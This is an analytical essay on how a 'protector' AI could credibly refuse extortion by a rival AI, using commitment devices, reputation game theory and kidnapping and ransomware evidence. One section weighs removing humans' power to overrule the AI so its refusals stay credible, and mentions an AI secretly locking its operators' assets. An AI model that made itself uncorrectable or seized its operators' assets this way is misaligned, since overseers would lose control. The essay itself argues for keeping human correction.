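A protector AI that can show it is unable to concede doesn't have to prove that it would choose not to. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window and the other sees it, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash, whether or not the first driver is brave.

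Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. The opponent has to see and understand the binding, or it gives up flexibility for nothing. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling later distinguished two ways a country can bind itself. It can get into a position where it cannot fail to react, as an army does by burning the bridge behind it, or into one where not reacting would do it too much harm. Schelling thought that when deterrence fails, it is usually because someone thought he saw an option that the other side had failed to give up.

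A protector can commit to refusing either by making itself unable to hand over what the rival wants or by making conceding worse for itself than refusing. Leskelä's *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* (2020) classified the mechanisms that advanced AI systems might use to bind themselves, including readable designs, repeated dealings, automatic mechanisms, a central arbiter, networks of trust and delegation to an agent with different goals. Each seemed to have serious drawbacks, and most were only sketches. Since then, researchers have worked out some of them in detail, especially gates that control what an AI agent can do.

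### Giving up control of the prize

The rival in the running example wants the protector's computing capacity. The protector could transfer it to a custodian whose instructions forbid releasing it to the rival. The rival would then gain nothing by threatening the protector, and would still lose 500 if it carried out the threat. The rival could check this by looking at who owns the machines and who has the passwords, which is much easier than predicting how a neural network will respond to a threat.

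The protector presumably needs the capacity for its own work, though. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a similar problem for states when they ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One of their ideas is for the country to house many of its AI chips in a jurisdiction where it has little control and use them remotely. If the country broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

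A protector could rent back the computing capacity it had given up. But it would then still decide what the chips compute, so a rival could demand that it run the rival's programs. The rival could also demand other things, such as money or access to the power grid. A protector that gave up everything a rival might want probably couldn't protect anybody.

### Requiring several keys

The protector could instead keep the power to concede but lock it so that several independent parties must all use their keys to release it. If each of three key-holders would give in to a serious threat 30 per cent of the time, and they decide independently, all three would give in only 2.7 per cent of the time. That is far below the deterrence threshold of one third for a rival that always follows through. A fourth key-holder would lower the chance to 0.8 per cent, which would deter even the rival that bluffs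 at a cost of 10. If any two of three keys were enough, so that losing one would not prevent a concession, the chance would be about 22 per cent.

The difficulty is that the key-holders may not decide independently. They would all hear the same threat against the same humans, and what persuaded one would probably persuade the others. Three copies of one model would in effect be a single key-holder. The rival can read the lock's code to see how many keys it requires, but it can't tell from the code whether one person secretly holds them all.

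States lock their nuclear weapons so that nobody can fire them without authorisation. As Patell and Guest point out, these locks constrain individuals but not the military as a whole. Similarly, requiring several people's keys to make a concession would stop one frightened engineer, but not a company that can appoint new key-holders.

### A deposit that the protector loses if it concedes

Schelling's essay on bargaining gives an example of the second way. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to convince the seller that he won't go above $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

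The protector could place a deposit with a third party and lose it if it ever conceded. Suppose the rival has made a threat that it is certain to carry out. Refusing costs the protector 10,000, and conceding costs 1,000 plus the deposit. Refusing is therefore the better choice when

1,000 + D > 10,000,

where D is the deposit. This means D must be more than 9,000. With a deposit of 9,500, conceding would cost 10,500, so refusing is better by 500. Even a protector that follows causal decision theory would then refuse. The rival can see this from the size of the deposit and makes no threat, and the protector eventually gets its money back. If the money could have earned 5 per cent a year elsewhere, the deposit costs the protector 475 a year, about half of one concession.

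A smaller deposit is also useful when the protector isn't sure that the threat is real.

| Deposit | Chance that the threat is real above which the protector does better to concede |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 4,000 | 50% |
| 8,000 | 90% |
| More than 9,000 | It never does better to concede |

With a deposit of 4,000 at stake, a bluffing rival would have to convince the protector that the threat was more likely real than not. Without the deposit, the rival would only have to convince it that the threat had a one-in-ten chance of being real.

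The figure of 9,000 holds only for this threat. A rival that can see the deposit may threaten more harm or ask for less. If it threatened 100,000 of harm for the same 1,000, the deposit would have to exceed 99,000. In general, the deposit must exceed the worst harm a rival could believably threaten minus the smallest demand it might make. A protector that cares more about the humans needs a larger deposit, because the same harm matters more to it. The protector must also mind losing the money. If the forfeited deposit went to a charity it valued, it would lose less by conceding than it appeared to.

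Several recent proposals would have AI agents put up deposits, but for ordinary commerce, not for deterring threats. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could deposit computing time and forfeit it if they broke a contract, but leaves the detailed design to future work. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) concerns smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that can hold and pay out money automatically.

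A smart contract can take the protector's deposit only if it gets reliable evidence that the protector conceded. It could detect a payment on its own blockchain, but somebody would have to report that the protector had handed over a password for the power grid, and neither the protector nor the rival would want to. Schelling noted that pledging a reputation works only if others can observe both the initial position and the final outcome, and the same is true of a deposit. A protector that could concede in secret would keep its deposit, so a rival that knew this would not be deterred.

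### Who can cancel the deposit?

Suppose the rival makes its threat anyway. A protector with a deposit of 9,500 faces a loss of 10,000 if it refuses. If the third party agreed to release the deposit for a fee, the protector could concede and lose only 1,000 plus the fee, so it would pay up to 9,000 for the release. The third party gets nothing if the protector refuses, so it has reason to accept even a small fee. A rival that foresees this will make the threat despite the deposit.

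Schelling saw the same problem in the house example. The seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, and threaten otherwise to sell for $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. One solution is to make bets with so many people that negotiating with all of them would be too expensive. Another is to use an institution that specialises in such contracts and depends on its reputation for never renegotiating. For example, a custodian that held deposits for 100 protectors and charged each 100 a year would earn 10,000 a year. If it released one deposit for 9,000, it could lose the whole business.

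A smart contract with no release function would leave nobody to negotiate with, but also nobody who could correct a mistake. If the contract wrongly registered a concession, the protector would lose 9,500 for nothing. A one per cent chance of this each year would cost it 95 a year on average, which it might accept, but a ten per cent chance would cost 950, nearly as much as conceding to one threat every year.

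A rival might also cause the false alarm deliberately. If it could forge evidence of a concession, it could threaten to make the protector lose its deposit unless the protector gave in. Patell and Guest discuss a similar risk for states that agree to an automatic punishment. The larger the punishment, the more certain a state would want to be that an adversary can't manipulate the trigger.

### A gate outside the AI

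*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) develops a more flexible version of the short program described in the previous section, which releases computing capacity only to recipients on a fixed list. The parties write their agreement as precise mathematical conditions. The AI agent then works inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, which controls everything the contract protects. Before each action, the agent must supply a proof that the action keeps to the contract in every case that could arise. A small program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

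The main example is a travel agency's AI that books a trip for a family. The AI may spend at most 2,000 euros, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. When a fraudulent email asks for the passport, the AI tries to send it to the address given. The Airlock doesn't detect the fraud, but it rejects the request because the address is not the consulate's. The AI never sees the contents of the passport.

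A gate like this could handle threats in the same way. The rival might frighten or persuade the protector, but the transfer would still fail because no valid proof for it exists. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold at every moment even if the agent is malicious. The result depends on assumptions about the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the accuracy of its descriptions of outside services, but not about the agent. A rival could therefore check the gate once, by reading its open code and using attestation to confirm that this code is running, without examining the protector.

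The framework is new, and the paper covers only one agent under one contract. Ciliberto and colleagues leave two questions for later work to test, namely whether agents can find the proofs without too much computation and whether people can write contracts that accurately express their intentions.

The hardest condition to write in a refusal policy is the one that separates extortion from trade. When no formula can settle a question, such as whether a hotel suits a family, the parties can appoint an "expert", for example a particular AI model with a particular prompt, and treat its verdict as the truth. The Airlock records the verdict, so asking again gets the same answer. Such an expert could judge whether a demand was extortion. But Ciliberto and colleagues warn that a hotel could write its description to win a good rating, and a rival could likewise disguise its demand as an offer to buy.

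A contract also stops binding the protector once it ends. The travel contract closes after 30 days, so if a protector's contract did the same, a rival could wait until day 31 to make its threat. Patell and Guest see the same weakness in deposits between states, because a state that meant to break its promise could wait until it got its money back.

Automatic rules also have a long record of false alarms. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* mentions that unforeseen details such as unusual weather have nearly led to mistaken nuclear launches. A gate that only blocks transfers can't start a war, but it could block electricity for a hospital because the request looked like a concession. A rival that learned how to trigger the block could do so deliberately to cause harm.

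### An arbiter that both sides trust

All of these devices need somebody to run them. In the model in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), a principal (the party an AI works for) fixes the rules before the AI reports to it, and an enforcement technology blocks any deviation by the AI. The paper describes this as an assumption about institutions, since the AI would sometimes gain by deviating.

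Leskelä proposed an arbiter far more capable than any of the AI systems it served. The systems would build it together, so that none of them could secretly bias it, and it would check whether each of them meant to keep its commitments. It would need no power to punish anyone. It would have to grow as its clients did, and the clients would supply its resources, which would make sense only if they gained more from reliable commitments than they gave up. Such an arbiter could confirm to rivals, at the protector's request, that the protector would refuse to give in to threats. An alternative that would take fewer resources is to use existing trust. If the rival trusts a third AI because of their shared history, and the third AI understands the protector because their designs are similar, the third AI can vouch for the protector.

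An arbiter could also hold the computing capacity. The rival might then threaten to harm the humans unless the arbiter released the capacity. An arbiter that cared little about these particular humans would find it easy to refuse, so its refusal would be more believable than the protector's. Schelling similarly argued that an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than its client can, because the company has a reputation to maintain in later cases.

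Arbiters have interests too, and one that knew how each protector responds to threats could sell that knowledge to rivals. *Conditional Recall* (2025) cites work by the economists Akbarpour and Li, who showed that many standard auction designs fail if the auctioneer can profit from the information it holds.

The protector should at least find it easier than an extortionist to get help from an honest institution. As *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* observes, a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to draft a contract binding him to kill his hostages.

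### What carries over from states

Patell and Guest divide the ways a state can make its promises believable into costly signals and foreclosure guarantees. A costly signal either shows what the state wants, through the loss it is willing to accept, or changes what it will want later. A foreclosure guarantee makes the forbidden act very difficult or impossible. The deposit is a costly signal, while the gate and the custodian are attempts at foreclosure.

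In one model, an aggressive state promises restraint, waits until it has powerful AI and then decides whether to break its promise. The promise holds only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain. The protector's deposit must meet the same condition. The gain from powerful AI could exceed any politically realistic penalty, and a protector has a similar problem if a rival can threaten much more harm than the deposit covers.

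Their argument about sunk costs, which a state incurs whatever it does later, applies only partly to threats. They find that such costs are useless for showing restraint, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from being trusted than a restrained one, and so would incur them too. With threats, however, a true refuser has more to lose than a pretender when a rival doubts it. A sunk cost can therefore reveal a true refuser, but as the previous section showed, the necessary sacrifice may be larger than the loss from conceding to every threat. A sunk cost also doesn't change the later choice between losing 1,000 and losing 10,000.

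A more important difference is that the rival has no reason to want the protector punished for conceding, since it got what it wanted. The victim of a state that broke a promise of restraint, by contrast, would want the state to lose its deposit. An outside party therefore has to watch for the protector's concessions and enforce the forfeit.

Foreclosure avoids the problem of setting the penalty but is harder to verify. To reassure its adversaries completely, the United States would have to show that its known AI systems could not or would not be used against them, and that it had no secret ones. A rival would likewise have to check the gate and look for assets outside it. Patell and Guest also raise the problem of succession, since a constrained AI might help to build a successor without the constraint. Simple conditions are easier to verify. A weapon that works only inside certain borders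 has to detect its location, whereas one that fires only in self-defence has to determine who attacked first. For the same reason, "nothing leaves this account before March" is a better condition for a gate than "nothing leaves under threat".

### Humans who can overrule the device

The operators of a protector can usually retrain, replace or overrule it. If a rival thinks the operators would step in and concede to a threat half the time, it will put the chance of a concession at 50 per cent or more, however firmly the AI itself would refuse. Once the rival had made the threat, the operators would have the same reason to give in as a protector with no binding commitment.

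Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, point out that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives people an incentive to hand such decisions to AI. They illustrate the danger with Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, a system the Soviet Union built to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. There would have been little chance to stop it once it was triggered. Perimeter was a poor deterrent in one respect, because the Soviet government told outsiders little about it.

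Keeping a human in charge does not always prevent mistakes. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system, but they trusted it. Human control can therefore weaken a deterrent without making it much safer.

Still, removing human control creates a serious safety risk. If the refusal rule is badly written or the AI misjudges a situation, nobody can correct it. Suppose a rival demands 1,000 and threatens harm worth 1,000,000, and the device refuses. The humans would almost certainly want it to concede but couldn't make it. If the rule allowed an exception for extreme cases, rivals would learn how much harm to threaten.

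A gate outside the AI reduces this cost because it separates control of the AI from control of the assets. The operators could shut down, retrain or replace the protector, and the gate would still block the transfer, since Ciliberto and colleagues' guarantee holds for any agent. The humans would give up only the power to release certain assets. They would keep the ability to correct an AI that behaves badly, which matters for AI safety. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses AI systems that verifiably commit not to interfere with humans' ability to override them, and argues that both sides could gain from this. That commitment is compatible with the gate as long as the humans install the gate themselves. A protector that secretly locked up its operators' assets to stop them from paying ransoms would be taking away their control.

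As a compromise, the operators could keep the power to open the gate, but it would open only 30 days after they asked. A rival that needed a quick answer would gain nothing by threatening. A patient rival could give the protector 31 days to concede, but the operators would then have a month to move the humans to safety or stop the rival. Schelling describes a similar case, in which a negotiator sends a messenger with a final offer and stays too far away to change it before time runs out.

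Developers who find even this too rigid could change what the protector cares about. Under a scheme called surrogate goals, an AI learns to care as much about preventing some additional act as about preventing the real harm. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tries to build this into language models. If the additional act is harmless to humans, a rival can threaten that instead, and nobody gets hurt if the protector refuses. Unlike a commitment never to give in, this doesn't make the rival worse off. But the protector may still concede, so threats can remain profitable. The scheme also works only if the rival believes that the AI really cares about preventing the additional act, and no lock or deposit can show that.

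## Does a record of past refusals persuade?

An AI's past conduct might show what it cares about, which a lock or a deposit cannot do. A protector that has refused to give in to ten real threats has given rivals some evidence without opening its code or giving up control of its assets. Governments that vow never to pay ransom rely on the same idea. Economists have studied when such a record should change anyone's expectations, and their first result was that it never should, at least when everyone knows how many threats are coming.

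### Why a fixed number of threats unravels

*The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978) describes a hypothetical chain with branches in 20 towns. In one town after another, a competitor decides whether to open a shop. If it does, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. Intuitively, the chain should fight the first few competitors to deter the rest.

Now suppose that rivals take the place of the competitors. Everyone knows that the protector will face exactly 20 of them in turn, that each one always carries out its threats, and that each can see how the protector treated the earlier ones. When the twentieth rival makes its threat, there are no later rivals for a refusal to deter. The protector would lose 1,000 by conceding and 10,000 by refusing, so it concedes. Refusing the nineteenth rival would not change what happens with the twentieth, so the protector concedes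 there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier rival. The rivals can foresee this, so all 20 make threats and the protector loses 20,000.

The argument holds even when past behavior contradicts it. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that if the chain had fought every earlier competitor, the next one would still expect it to share the market. Likewise, after the protector had refused nineteen rivals, the twentieth would still expect it to give in, because on this theory past refusals have no bearing on what the protector will do next.

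Selten did not believe that people would behave this way. In the 1974 version of his paper he wrote of a "disturbing disagreement between plausible game behavior and game theoretical reasoning", and he thought a theory of limited rationality was needed to explain what people do. Kamiński (2017) notes that later experiments made reasoning backwards from the end less appealing in some games.

Milgrom and Roberts point out that the unravelling happens only if every rival knows that the protector would rather concede, knows that the other rivals know it, and so on without end. Very little doubt is enough to prevent it.

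### A small chance that the protector means it

In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) changed one thing in Selten's story: competitors think there is a small chance that the chain prefers a price war to sharing the market. Applied to the protector, this means rivals think there is a small chance that it is a true refuser. Otherwise it is a pretender, which would rather concede but can refuse if that helps it later.

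If an AI that only pretends it will never give in does give in, it reveals the pretence, and every later rival then threatens it. If it refuses, later rivals remain unsure which type it is. It therefore has a reason to refuse while it still expects to face many rivals. A rival that understands this expects either type to refuse and makes no threat.

Kreps and Wilson work through a case in which a competitor gains as much from peaceful sharing as it loses in a price war, and believes there is a one in ten chance that the chain is tough. The chain's reputation keeps every competitor out until three are left. At that point a weak chain fights only one time in three, so the third-from-last competitor faces a 40 per cent chance of a fight and enters. If the chain does fight, the estimated chance that it is tough rises from 10 to 25 per cent, which leaves the next competitor indifferent between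 entering and staying out. If that competitor enters and the chain fights again, the estimate rises to 50 per cent. A weak chain always shares in the last town.

Even if competitors initially see only a one in a thousand chance that the chain is tough, they stay out as long as more than ten towns remain. If they see no chance, they all enter, as in Selten's result.

Milgrom and Roberts reached the same conclusion from a different doubt, with competitors who suspect that the firm might be following a fixed rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. They also found that the more often a firm can use a reputation, the more the reputation is worth and the more the firm will pay to acquire it. They cite government studies of shipping lines that sent "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers on price.

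In these models, a refusal is evidence of sincerity only when a pretender might have conceded. Rivals therefore learn nothing from an early refusal, since a pretender would have refused at that stage too. They also learn nothing if nobody threatens the protector. Rivals stay away early on because both types have reason to refuse, not because past refusals have convinced them that this protector is sincere.

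Paul Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that a reputation can work even when nobody is fooled. Suppose every rival privately knows that the protector is only pretending it would never give in, but none is sure that the others know. The protector may still refuse threats to protect its reputation with the others, and each rival, expecting that, leaves it alone.

Rivals can build reputations too. In a second model, Kreps and Wilson let the chain face a single competitor many times, with each side unsure whether the other is tough. In each round, a weak player on either side gives in with a small probability and otherwise holds out for one more round, so both can run up avoidable losses. A protector in this position would keep refusing while the rival kept harming the humans. The stakes in the running example also favor the rival. A single later concession would gain it more than the 500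 it loses by carrying out a threat, whereas the protector needs many quiet rounds to make up for one refusal.

### How many threats must one refusal deter?

When a rival is certain to carry out its threat, a pretender loses 9,000 more by refusing than by conceding. If it concedes, every later rival takes 1,000 from it, so refusing saves it 1,000 for each later rival that stays away as a result. Imitating a refuser therefore breaks even if it deters nine later threats and leaves the pretender better off if it deters more.

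The textbook game favors the imitator far more than the running example does. Kreps and Wilson mostly assume that the chain gains more from keeping one competitor out than it loses in a price war, so deterring one competitor makes up for one fight. In the running example, the gain from deterring a threat is only a ninth of the loss from a refusal. Kreps and Wilson note that even when deterring a competitor gains less than a fight loses, competitors still stay out if enough towns remain, but they don't say how many are enough.

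Their reasoning gives a rough estimate of how many threats a pretender would have to refuse. The rival in the example threatens only if it thinks the chance of a refusal is at most two thirds. If the protector then refuses, Bayes' rule raises the rival's estimate that it is a true refuser by a factor of at least 1.5. Seventeen such refusals would raise the estimate from one in a thousand to at least 98 per cent. On a slightly cautious count, a pretender would have to refuse at most 18 threats before rivals stopped threatening it. It would lose 18 × 9,000 = 162,000, which 162 deterred threats would make up for. With more than 180 opportunities still to come, a pretender would be sure to refuse, so a rival would have no reason to threaten it.

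| Rival's initial estimate that the protector is a true refuser | Opportunities left that deter rivals with textbook payoffs | Opportunities left that are certainly enough in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 6 | more than 60 |
| 1 in 100 | 12 | more than 120 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18 | more than 180 |

The middle column keeps the rival's payoffs from the example and changes only the protector's. The right-hand column is an upper limit, so deterrence may begin sooner. But a protector that expects five threats in its lifetime cannot count on this mechanism, since a pretender in that position would concede to the first threat.

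An AI that truly won't give in can provide strong evidence of this by refusing when few threats remain, because a pretender would no longer benefit from refusing. A refusal proves little when hundreds of threats remain, since a pretender would refuse too, but rivals then have reason not to threaten either kind of AI.

The future also has to matter enough to the pretender. If each opportunity counts for a fraction r of the one before it, an endless run of deterred threats is worth 1,000 × r/(1 − r), which exceeds 9,000 only if r is above 0.9. If r is below 0.9, a pretender concedes to the first threat, by Kreps and Wilson's formula. Rivals who know this will threaten unless they already think the protector is at least two thirds likely to be a true refuser.

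### When rivals see the commitment through a blur

The models so far assume that some chains are tough. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, asked what would happen if toughness were a choice. In their model, there is a small probability that the chain has a device that binds it to a plan of its choosing, with a response fixed in advance for every market. Competitors see the plan through a signal that is nearly always right but could show any plan, whatever the chain had chosen. The rest of the model follows Kreps and Wilson.

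Reputation then breaks down completely. In the only equilibrium every competitor enters, and the chain never fights.

Any signal can arise by mistake, so competitors who have worked out which plan a bound chain would choose treat a surprising signal as an error. This means the chain cannot persuade them by choosing a different plan. Suppose its plan includes a fight, and consider the last market where it does. An unbound chain would share that market, since it has nothing left to protect. Until then it has copied the bound chain exactly, so competitors have learned nothing. They still think a bound chain unlikely, and the next competitor enters. But then the bound chain would have done better to share that market too. The plan therefore cannot have a last fight, which means it has no fights.

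For a protector, it matters where rivals think its refusals come from. If they think some AIs are refusers by nature, the small chance that the protector is one of them deters threats. If they think a developer chooses each AI's policy for its consequences, and they can observe that choice only roughly, they may ignore the signal. Adolph and Wolfstetter acknowledge a limit to this result. They did not let the chain commit to a plan that includes random choices, and in a related game with a single commitment, allowing such plans restores an equilibrium in which commitment keeps its value.

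### Kidnappers and governments that say they will not pay

Hostage-taking is the closest human parallel to the protector's problem, and governments have followed different policies on it for half a century. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018), a review for the RAND Corporation, traces the American policy to an episode in March 1973. Members of the Palestinian group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of the man who had killed Robert Kennedy. When a reporter asked President Nixon about the demand, he improvised an answer, saying the government would not give in to blackmail. Hours later the hostage-takers killed two Americans and a Belgian.

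It is hard to tell whether a record of refusals deters kidnappers, because the kidnappings it prevents never happen. Jenkins used a University of Maryland database that lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016, about eight a year. There were 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s, 48 in the 2000s and 46 from 2010 to 2016. He saw no clear pattern in such small numbers. The database also lists 149 British, 143 French and 108 German victims. The United States and Britain, which have the firmest policies of refusal, head the list, but they also have many citizens abroad and foreign policies that make enemies.

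Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tried to get round this by comparing groups of countries over time: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries that reportedly pay. Their statistical model treats kidnappings as random events, lets the data determine when the underlying rate shifts, and relates that rate to the terrorists' success in winning concessions. Depending on the group of countries, success encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, and 26 to 57 per cent more over the longer period from 1978. According to Jenkins, they also estimated that the United States and Britain had avoided an 87 per cent increase in the median rate by refusing concessions. He also reports from their study that a smaller share of cases ended in concessions than public debate might suggest.

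| Hostages' nationality | Concessions, 1978–2000 | Concessions, 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries reported to pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

The kidnappings continued even though every figure is below one third. This is consistent with the deterrence threshold, which depends on what the kidnapper stands to win and lose. Jenkins reports that Uruguay's Tupamaro guerrillas needed about 30 bank robberies to raise a million dollars, while guerrillas in Argentina could raise more than that with a single kidnapping. If a kidnapping cost 50,000 dollars in effort and risk and a ransom brought in 2 million, kidnappers would break even by succeeding about one time in 40.

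Following the same countries over time removes fixed differences between them, such as the United States being a large and conspicuous target, but not differences that change. After 2001, al-Qaeda's affiliates expanded in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find than Americans. A rise in European kidnappings might therefore reflect where the kidnappers were as much as the ransoms governments had paid for earlier victims. This study comes closest to isolating the effect of deterrence but does not fully isolate it.

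*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a report by the Washington research institute New America, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, finding no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. It compiled 1,185 cases of Westerners taken hostage by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001. Americans came first with 225, followed by Italians with 148, French citizens with 143 and Britons with 137. These totals don't account for how many people of each nationality were living and working within reach of the kidnappers, so they can't show whether US ransom policy kept the American figure down.

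New America has much firmer evidence on what happens after capture. Jihadist groups released 81 per cent of their hostages from EU countries other than Britain, but only 25 per cent of the Americans and 33 per cent of the Britons. Americans made up about a fifth of all the hostages but almost half of the 90 whom captors murdered. *Held Hostage*, a study by the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, describes how the Islamic State released an Italian hostage in May 2014 and beheaded a British one four months later. According to Jenkins, the same study found that jihadists executed 47 per cent of their American hostages and 12 per cent of other Westerners.

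Washington's ransom policy is probably only part of the reason. The captors hated the United States and were at war with it, so they might have killed more Americans whatever the policy. We cannot separate the effect of refusing ransoms from the effect of attempting rescues in the French figures. France tried to move towards refusal in 2010, and 12 of the 16 French deaths in New America's records came afterwards. But the change began with a failed rescue raid, later raids killed hostages or provoked reprisals, and France went on paying some ransoms.

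A refusal policy can affect which hostages die without affecting whom kidnappers take. Jenkins thinks that most kidnappers act opportunistically and may not know a victim's nationality beforehand, and that criminal gangs sometimes sell their captives to terrorists, who then decide whom to ransom and whom to kill. The equivalent in the running example is a rival that injures the humans before finding out which AI protects them. Refusing that rival's demands would bring the full loss without having deterred the attack.

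He suggests that the policy has a weak effect because kidnappers may not know about it, may not believe it, or may not care. Eighteen of the 356 American cases involved remote tribal groups or individuals, some of them mentally ill, who probably knew nothing of the policy. In 118, the kidnappers were unknown and seem mostly to have been criminals after cash, who would take it from a family or an employer as readily as from a government. Others wanted publicity, or used their hostages as shields against bombing, and got what they wanted without a concession.

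Refusal by one party can also shift threats onto another. When Argentina's government took a hard line in the 1970s, guerrillas turned to companies, and ransom demands climbed from tens of thousands to tens of millions of dollars. Brazil gave way each time, freeing 15 prisoners for the American ambassador, then 40 for the German and 70 for the Swiss. Jenkins considers the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping stronger than the evidence that refusals prevent it. He found that arresting kidnappers and breaking up their organisations had more effect than either policy. Reputation models leave out these arrests and breakups, but the formula for the deterrence threshold can represent them as a larger c.

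### Ransoms that governments deny paying

A record of past refusals persuades only to the extent that it is accurate. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, European governments all deny paying ransoms, although there is plenty of evidence that they do, sometimes many millions. A 2014 opinion piece in Boston University's *POV* noted that France and Spain had implicitly acknowledged helping to arrange payments. While the Reagan administration was secretly selling arms to Iran to bring hostages home, the captors in Lebanon seized more people, whom Jenkins describes as a "bank account" to trade with.

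Secrecy hides a concession from voters much better than from kidnappers, because the group that received the money knows about it and may tell others. Secret payments also make it harder to believe governments that really refuse. Jenkins found that even when rescuers freed hostages, terrorists elsewhere sometimes thought the rescue story was a cover for a concession. After Qatar negotiated the release of the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis in Syria in 2014, everyone involved denied paying a ransom, but many people assumed someone had.

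How much a clean record should persuade a rival depends on how often hidden concessions come to light. Suppose rivals start out thinking an AI is equally likely to be a true refuser or a pretender that always concedes in secret. If half of all secret concessions leak, an incident without a leak is twice as likely with a refuser as with a pretender. Two clean incidents then lower the estimated chance of a concession to 20 per cent, which deters the rival that always follows through. If only one concession in ten leaks, it takes seven clean incidents to bring that chance below one third, and 44 to deter the rival that loses 10 by bluffing.

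Outsiders can confirm some refusals without a leak, because the threatened harm visibly happened. A government that only pretended to refuse a ransom would rarely let the hostage be killed, so the killing is the most convincing evidence to outsiders that it did not pay. Likewise, the refusals in the protector's record that are hardest to fake are those in which humans came to harm.

### Ransomware

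Ransomware criminals lock a victim's files, or steal them and threaten to publish them, and demand money. They make thousands of threats a year, so there is much more data than on kidnapping. Coveware, a firm that negotiates for victims, reported that 85 per cent of its clients paid in early 2019 and 23 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims paid about 1.25 billion dollars in total in 2023 and about 820 million in 2025. Yet Chainalysis also reported in 2026 that the number of victims attackers claimed had risen by about half in a year.

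The falling payments look like a growing habit of refusal, but the rising number of attacks suggests that it has not deterred attackers much. Attacks cost little to launch, so even if only one victim in four pays, that is far more than attackers need to make them worthwhile. Neither series isolates the effect of refusal. Coveware's data cover only the victims who hire it, and police broke up some of the largest gangs during the same years. Better backups also make it easier to refuse, but they do so largely by removing the threat, since victims can restore their own files.

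North Carolina and Florida bar public bodies from paying ransoms, and in July 2025 the British government announced plans for a similar ban covering the public sector and operators of critical infrastructure. A ban has an advantage over a private resolution to refuse, because attackers can look up the law that gives a hospital manager a reason not to pay. A test of whether a ban deters attacks would compare attacks on the bodies it covers with attacks on similar bodies it does not cover, before and after it took effect. Even then, a fall in attacks on the covered bodies might show only that attackers had moved on to the others, as guerrillas did in Argentina. The test should count attacks rather than just reported payments, because victims have a reason to hide payments once paying is illegal.

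### Do states learn from each other's resolve?

Political scientists disagree about whether a government that stands firm in one crisis changes what its adversaries expect in the next. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer drew on psychology to argue that people attribute unwelcome behaviour to character and welcome behaviour to circumstances. When an adversary stands firm, leaders therefore attribute it to the adversary's character. When it backs down, they attribute that to circumstances and expect it to be firm next time. Mercer concluded that fighting to preserve a reputation for resolve is rarely worthwhile. His theory is more encouraging for the protector than for the governments he was advising, since a rival would attribute the protector's refusals to its character and a concession to circumstances.

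Daryl Press doubted that the past matters much. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), he compared records of leaders' deliberations in the 1930s, the Berlin crises and the Cuban missile crisis, and found that the leaders judged a threat by the other side's present power and interests. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev issued ultimatums over Berlin and let them lapse, but Western leaders did not take his later threats less seriously. A rival that reasoned like these leaders would ignore a protector's past refusals. It would consider only the protector's present choice between losing 1,000 people by conceding and 10,000 by refusing, and would expect it to concede.

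Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo answered both in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). They argued that if reputations work, most of the effect comes before a crisis, when leaders decide whom to challenge, so historians who read the minutes of a crisis are studying cases in which deterrence has already failed. In their statistical analysis of international disputes, states that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges later. The analysis addresses that selection problem but leaves another, because a state that backs down may have weaknesses the statistics miss, which would attract challengers anyway.

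The disagreement is partly about which adversaries one observes, so it is easier to reconcile than it first appears. A record of refusals may deter most challengers but do little to sway the few who threaten the protector anyway. The protector's policy is meant mainly to influence the first group.

### Language models in repeated games

Language models respond strongly to what others did before. In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (2025), Elif Akata and colleagues had several models play simple two-player games over ten rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once, though it became more forgiving when told that the other player sometimes made mistakes. Its reaction to a single defection resembles the assumption in the reputation models that one concession permanently ends a reputation for refusing. If rivals judge protectors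 as harshly, one concession could cancel a long run of refusals.

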